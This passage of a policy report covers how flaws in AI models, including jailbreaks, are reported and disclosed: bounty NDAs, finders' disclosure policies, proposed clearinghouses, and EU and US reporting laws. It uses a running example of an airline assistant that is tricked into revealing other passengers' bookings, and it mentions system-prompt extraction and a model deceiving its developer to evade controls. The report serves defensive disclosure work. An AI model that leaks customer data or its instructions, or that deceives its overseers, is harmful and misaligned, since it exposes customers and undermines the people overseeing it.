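A public technique gets the full score on the last point, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The total determines the severity level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower.

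Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that disclosure before a fix is a serious risk, but they object that the NDAs still apply after the fix, which in their view protects a company's reputation more than it protects the public. A provider could reply that an old jailbreak often helps people find the next one. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact prompts, but a weaker one for forbidding a finder to tell anyone that a jailbreak existed and how long the provider took to fix it.

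These agreements have no end date, unlike CERT/CC's embargoes. The July 2026 guide from CISA and its partners advises suppliers against blanket NDAs. Some skilled finders refuse to sign, including one quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave who would otherwise have liked to take part. Others publish their jailbreaks on social media, which is worse for the provider than a report under a time-limited embargo.

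Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also have an incentive not to acknowledge reports of dangerous flaws, because recording one may create evidence for a later negligence claim. They show that AI companies care about liability, but not that any company ignored a report for this reason. They recognise that understaffing or disorganisation would look the same from outside.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, so freer and better-paid reporting would benefit people like them. But their account of trying to report jailbreaks is first-hand, and a provider could easily correct it by publishing its terms and response times.

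They want NDAs to let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. They also want exceptions for telling governments and for telling other developers whose models have the same flaw. They don't propose an exception for telling application deployers.

For a weapons jailbreak, leaving deployers out is defensible, because telling them would add to the risk of a leak and prevent little harm.

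Applying the same exclusion to the booking flaw would be a mistake, though the researcher probably wouldn't face such a strict NDA. The flaw has nothing to do with biological weapons, so it doesn't belong in either weapons bounty. The researcher would more likely report it to the public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March for abuse and safety risks, including those that don't count as security vulnerabilities. If a provider's terms did prevent the researcher from telling the airline, a narrow exception would be enough. It could let a finder tell a deployer what its product does wrong and which permission to remove, without revealing the input.

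Deployers should also be careful with providers' severity ratings. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak by what a hacker gains from it and doesn't measure the harm to a deployer's customers. An input that makes an assistant reveal a stranger's booking doesn't give anyone new hacking skills, so it might score zero on the first criterion, which ends the scoring. Anthropic also excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its hidden instructions, which it does not consider a cyber-security risk. An airline with confidential rules in its assistant's instructions might consider this a risk, so a finder who can extract them should write to the airline.

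### Policies that finders set for themselves

Some organisations that test AI systems have published rules for their own disclosures. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit last updated on 27 August 2026, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could use to cause concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Most ordinary security holes qualify, as do some universal jailbreaks. Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation and poor responses to people in a mental health crisis.

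Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will normally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

For a behavioural flaw, it decides case by case whether to give any advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a model flatters its users, for example, publishing at once could help people choose a better product without giving attackers anything useful.

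The airline's flaw is hard to classify. It clearly meets the first two conditions for a security vulnerability, but a provider may not know how to train the weakness out of its model. If no fix is feasible, the flaw would count as behavioural, and advance notice would be optional. Transluce would probably still give notice, because publishing the flaw would help attackers.

The condition about a fix makes sense for deciding whether to give the provider time, since a provider that can't repair its model has less use for advance notice. But the airline most needs a private warning when no fix is coming, so the condition makes less sense for it.

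If a security vulnerability may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell other developers and the platforms that host the affected system. Its policy doesn't mention application deployers. The airline might count as a "system developer", since it built the assistant, but a finder following the policy could easily overlook the airline. Transluce also warns that the NDAs it sometimes signs to get special access to a model may override the policy.

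HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* is more helpful to deployers in one respect, because HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, says it wants to advise affected parties on risks and mitigations as well as help vendors with fixes. It normally publishes after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the vendor is unlikely to have a fix by then, HiddenLayer expects the vendor to publish an advisory with possible mitigations, and may then share details to help others protect themselves. An airline could use that advice, but would probably receive it at the same time as everyone else.

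HiddenLayer sets stricter terms for people who find flaws in its own products, requiring them to give it at least 90 days' written notice before they tell anyone else.

Anthropic also considers downstream users when it finds a flaw. It says it waits after a patch is released before publishing the full technical details, to give these users time to install the patch. A similar delay after a provider changes a hosted model would give the airline time to test its assistant and search its logs, if somebody told it about the flaw.

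### Sharing between providers, and an independent clearinghouse

If providers shared reports with each other, a finder would not need to contact them all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, has brokered an information-sharing agreement for this purpose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it covers members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until members publish this, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member usually reaches the others. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence of sharing between competitors, but private sharing would be hard to detect.

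An airline does not develop frontier models, so it has no role in this agreement, but it could benefit indirectly. If its provider learned from a competitor that a flaw might affect both companies' models, the provider could check its own models and warn its customers. It is unclear whether the agreement lets a member pass on such information.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed an independent Disclosure Coordination Center to receive standardised reports and send them to everyone with a stake in them. FLARE-AI now does part of this job, but it can reach only a few recipients.

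Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more powerful body, a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, rate them on a common scale and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo of limited length. Afterwards it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund that the developers contributed to. It would also publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. An airline choosing between two models could use those figures even if the clearinghouse never notified it of a flaw.

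This plan has some drawbacks that FLARE-AI avoids. The clearinghouse would have to store reports about unrepaired flaws, which would make it a target for attackers. It would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, which might deter finders who want to stay anonymous for fear of legal trouble. It would depend on the developers for money and cooperation while publishing unflattering figures about them. A government body might depend on them less, but *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts doubt the American government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, can deliver what officials have promised.

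Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a finder to be able to reach "every affected party" with a single report. But when they describe whom the clearinghouse would notify, they mention only developers and governments. The clearinghouse could also reach deployers without a public list of who uses which model. The provider or the cloud company could forward the notice to its customers, keep its customer list private, and tell the clearinghouse how many customers had received the notice and how many had confirmed acting on it.

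## Legal duties and government clearinghouses

A finder can ask a model provider to warn its customers, and a coordinator can repeat the request, but neither can compel it to. Several laws now require companies to report certain flaws and incidents. Most of these reports go to a regulator, and the few that reach companies building on a model are usually due only after an attack or some other harm.

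The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of hardware and software products, and the EU's AI Act covers AI models and systems. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York cover developers of the most powerful models. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies when personal data leaks. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities but does not require companies to report anything.

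| Law, and start of the duty | Who must tell | Whom | About what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 (11 December 2027) | Manufacturer of a product | Maker or maintainer of a component | A vulnerability in the component | On identifying it; no fixed deadline |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (11 September 2026) | Manufacturer | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe incident | 24 hours; more detail by 72 hours |
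| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (11 September 2026) | Manufacturer | Affected users; all users where appropriate | The same | No fixed number of hours |
| AI Act, Article 53 (2 August 2025) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on the model | Its capabilities and limitations | No fixed deadline; must stay up to date |
| AI Act, Article 55 (2 August 2025) | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay |
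| AI Act, Article 73 (originally 2 August 2026) | Provider of a high-risk system | National regulator | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; sooner for the gravest |
| AI Act, Article 26 (originally 2 August 2026) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider, then the regulator | Serious incidents | Immediately |
| SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
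| RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Large developer of frontier models | New York State | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| GDPR (25 May 2018) | Company responsible for the data | Data protection regulator; affected people if the risk to them is high | A breach of personal data | 72 hours for the regulator; people without undue delay |
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) | Nobody | – | – | – |

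### Reporting a component's flaw to its maker

CERT/CC and FIRST advise a company that finds a flaw in a supplier's component to report it upstream. Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Obligations of Economic Operators* reproduces, makes this compulsory for manufacturers. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. It must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product.

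The Act does less for other companies that use the same component. A maker that sells the component commercially must publish information about a vulnerability once a security update is available. Before then, it must warn its customers only if attackers are already using the vulnerability or a severe incident has occurred.

The duty to report such attacks began on 11 September 2026, while most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Article 14 requires the manufacturer to notify the national response team and ENISA at the same time, through a single platform (Springlex, *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, reported in June that the platform would launch without a way for companies' software to file reports, so staff would have to enter them by hand.

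The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and what they can do to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national response team may tell them instead.

### Whether a hosted model counts as a component

The duty to report upstream applies only if the model is a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, so it is unclear whether a model running on someone else's servers counts.

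The Act probably doesn't cover the assistant on the airline's website. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that software counts as a product only if a user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it. Software that a company runs remotely for its users regularly falls outside the Act. But if the airline puts the same assistant in a phone app, the app is a product and the airline is its manufacturer.

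A product also includes its "remote data processing", meaning remotely run software that the manufacturer designed or had built under its responsibility and that the product needs for one of its functions. Sorena AI's *CRA Remote Data Processing Solutions FAQ* (2026), which explains the Commission's March 2026 draft of the guidance, says that a general-purpose service from another company doesn't normally qualify. A hosted model is therefore probably part of the product when its provider offers it in its own chatbot app, but not when the airline rents it for the airline's app.

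According to Sorena AI, the draft treats an outside service that a product needs "more like a third-party component", so the manufacturer has to assess the risks and exercise due diligence. The duty to report vulnerabilities upstream may also apply to such services, since it is in the same article as the due-diligence duty. It would be odd to require a manufacturer to examine its supplier's security but not to report a flaw it finds.

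The competing reading is that something treated like a component is still not a component. The airline's app integrates a connection to the model, not the model itself. In another of the draft's examples, a manufacturer should not treat a mobile phone network like a component if the product contains none of the network company's software. The airline's app may contain none of the model provider's software either.

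The first reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because a phone network only carries messages, whereas the model does the work the assistant exists to do. But the guidance is not binding, and Orrick notes that the Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance. An airline that is unsure can report the flaw, which takes only an email to a company it already has a contract with.

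Downloaded weights are a clearer case. If the airline includes them in its app, or runs them on its own server to support the app, the model looks much more like an ordinary software component.

Suppose the assistant is in the airline's app in March 2028, when the whole Act applies. The researcher writes to the airline on 1 March, and on the first reading the airline must report the model's weakness to the provider. It doesn't yet have to notify the authorities, because a researcher's good-faith test is not an attack. At 9 a.m. on 12 March, the airline finds in its logs that on 10 March an attacker used the assistant's excessive access to read bookings. It must send the authorities a first warning by 9 a.m. on 13 March and a fuller report by 9 a.m. on 15 March. It must also inform the affected passengers. If a restriction on the assistant is ready on 13 March, the final report is due by 27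 March.

These periods start when the airline becomes aware of the attack. Orrick reports that the Commission interprets awareness in line with the EU's guidelines on data breaches, under which a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. If nobody tells the airline what to look for in its logs, it may never become reasonably certain.

Nothing in this example requires the provider of a hosted model to warn the airline or the hotel group. The draft guidance leaves that mainly to contracts. According to Sorena AI, the guidance encourages manufacturers to make sure their cloud suppliers tell them about changes, and suggests that service agreements can include assurances about how the supplier handles vulnerabilities. An airline could ask for early notice of flaws it can mitigate, though a small customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms.

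### What model providers owe downstream companies under the AI Act

The AI Act's terms differ from CERT/CC's. The airline is both the "provider" and the "deployer" of an AI system if it built its assistant and put it into service under its own name. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

That company must give the airline documentation that lets it understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and keep the documentation up to date. The required contents include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data, but there is no entry for known vulnerabilities.

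The airline could argue that a newly discovered tendency to ignore instructions is a limitation, so the provider has to add it to the documentation. The provider could reply that the documentation is meant to help companies build products, not to announce security flaws. The airline's argument is stronger if the provider doesn't expect to fix the weakness soon, because the weakness is then a lasting property of the model. Even so, the Act sets no deadline for adding it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories normally answer requests for further information within 14 days, but the airline has to know what to ask.

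Most providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide this documentation. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

Providers of those models must also report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as damage to property. Providers must send the reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but they do not have to send a copy to other companies that use the model.

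The Act requires more cooperation along the supply chain for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Suppose the parcel company also buys a system that uses the model to rank applications from drivers. The system's maker must have a written agreement with the model provider about the information and technical help the maker needs. If the maker later has to correct or withdraw the system because it breaks the Act's requirements, the maker must inform the parcel company. After a serious incident, the parcel company must immediately tell the maker and then the regulator.

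These rules come closest to the private notice the airline needs, but they probably don't apply to a customer-service assistant. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

Like any company that builds on a general-purpose model, the airline has one right against the model's provider, which is to complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the Act. A complaint could help if the provider refuses to supply documentation, but it would be too slow to protect passengers from an attack this week.

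### Catastrophic incidents under the American state laws

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are defined by the amount of computation used to train them. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as such an incident if it leads to death or injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if this clearly raises such a risk.

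A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter normal period of 72 hours for large developers.

Neither law would require a report about the airline's assistant. Reading a stranger's booking does real harm, but far less than these thresholds require. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer reports it to the state and has no duty under these laws to notify application deployers or their customers.

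### Personal data and the passengers

For the airline's passengers, the GDPR matters more than the laws about AI. If an attacker reads their bookings, the airline must notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the passengers if the risk to them is high. These duties apply whether the assistant is on a website or in an app, and whichever model it uses.

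Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on the airline's behalf, as a cloud company does, must also tell the airline without undue delay when it learns of a breach. The Vertex AI fault could have triggered this duty if the misdirected responses contained personal data. But if the data leaks through the airline's own assistant, the cloud company may not notice. The GDPR also does not require a warning about a flaw that has not yet leaked any data.

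### Duties of an independent finder

None of these laws requires an independent researcher to report a flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone notify a national response team or ENISA without taking on new obligations. If the notice concerns a vulnerability that attackers are using, the response team must inform the manufacturer. SB 53 requires California to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but nobody outside the developer has to use it.

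A finder may still have other duties, such as those under an agreement with a provider or from a job at one of the companies. The law may also limit how a finder tests. Executive Order 14409 directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to gain illegal access to computers. *Policy Pulse* considers the order's wording worth watching because it resembles that of the country's main anti-hacking law. The legal risk is another reason for the researcher to use a test assistant instead of live ones.

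A finder who gives a company good evidence of an attack may start the company's reporting deadline. It is therefore useful for the finder to state separately what they tested and whether there is any sign that someone else has used the flaw.

### Gold Eagle

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, find and validate them, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026.

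The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with CISA and the Department of War. The White House's launch statement (2026) mentions open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies but doesn't name any. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* also says the private participants were still unknown. Participation is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). An official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

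Sources don't quite agree on whether reports go first to Gold Eagle or to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and that reports meeting CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE. The law firm Steptoe says that anyone can report through VINCE, which refers the report to Gold Eagle.

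CISA launched VINCE-NT, its own replacement for VINCE, on 17 September, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). CISA promises stronger support for cases with many parties, which would suit a flaw that affects several model providers. The August descriptions of Gold Eagle don't explain how it fits with the new platform.

### Whether Gold Eagle accepts flaws in AI models

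Gold Eagle seems to be for ordinary software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities", and CISA describes the clearinghouse as handling "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September 2026 note from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure and adds that incident reports stay in their existing channels.

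The order doesn't expressly exclude flaws in models, and it would easily cover some AI cases. The PandasAI flaw was in a software library, so an AI tool that found a similar one could presumably report it to Gold Eagle. A model's tendency to ignore instructions fits less well, because there may be no patch to distribute. The researcher in the example should go to CERT/CC, which has already published notes on jailbreaks, because a report to Gold Eagle might not reach the right people.

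In January 2025, CISA had already published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about threats to AI models, as Axios reported in *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). Axios noted that companies running a model in their own applications could be hacked if they failed to patch new flaws. This warning fits the airline's position better than anything in the Gold Eagle announcements.

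### Criticism of the clearinghouse, and the official answers

*Policy Pulse* objected in June that the order did not specify how newly found vulnerabilities would reach the people who could fix them. CISA's decision to connect Gold Eagle to VINCE partly addresses this objection. Other critics doubt that CERT/CC, which runs VINCE, can handle the volume of reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.

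Moussouris also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and that the Treasury lacks CERT/CC's long relationships with researchers and vendors. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security firm Corridor, sees no need for a new government body and would rather restaff CISA. Both work in the industry, and another expert quoted, Dan Lorenc, is chief executive of Chainguard, which has its own coordination project. Private projects compete with Gold Eagle for reports and attention, though the experts' commercial interests don't make their objections wrong.

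Getting flaws fixed may be a bigger problem than getting them reported. Moussouris notes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that developers had patched only 97, or about 6%, of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs Anthropic had reported. She adds that a central body can't set the right order of repairs for a hospital, a bank and a government agency all at once. The same would be true of a model flaw, since the airline's assistant can change bookings, while another company's may only answer questions about opening hours.

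CISA has responded to the charge of duplication by saying that Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces private and community efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. On secrecy, an official told The Record that administrators were creating a system to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks. Neither response addresses the shortage of analysts.

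Companies may also hesitate to report flaws without legal protection. The official said that Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the official warned that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew it.

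Even some critics of the clearinghouse think it could usefully warn the companies that run affected systems. Lorenc thinks government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. Moussouris thinks a body that confirmed findings and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. Airlines are part of the critical infrastructure that Gold Eagle is supposed to protect, so it could in principle advise them to restrict an assistant's permissions while a provider repairs its model, but it would first have to accept the report of the model's flaw.
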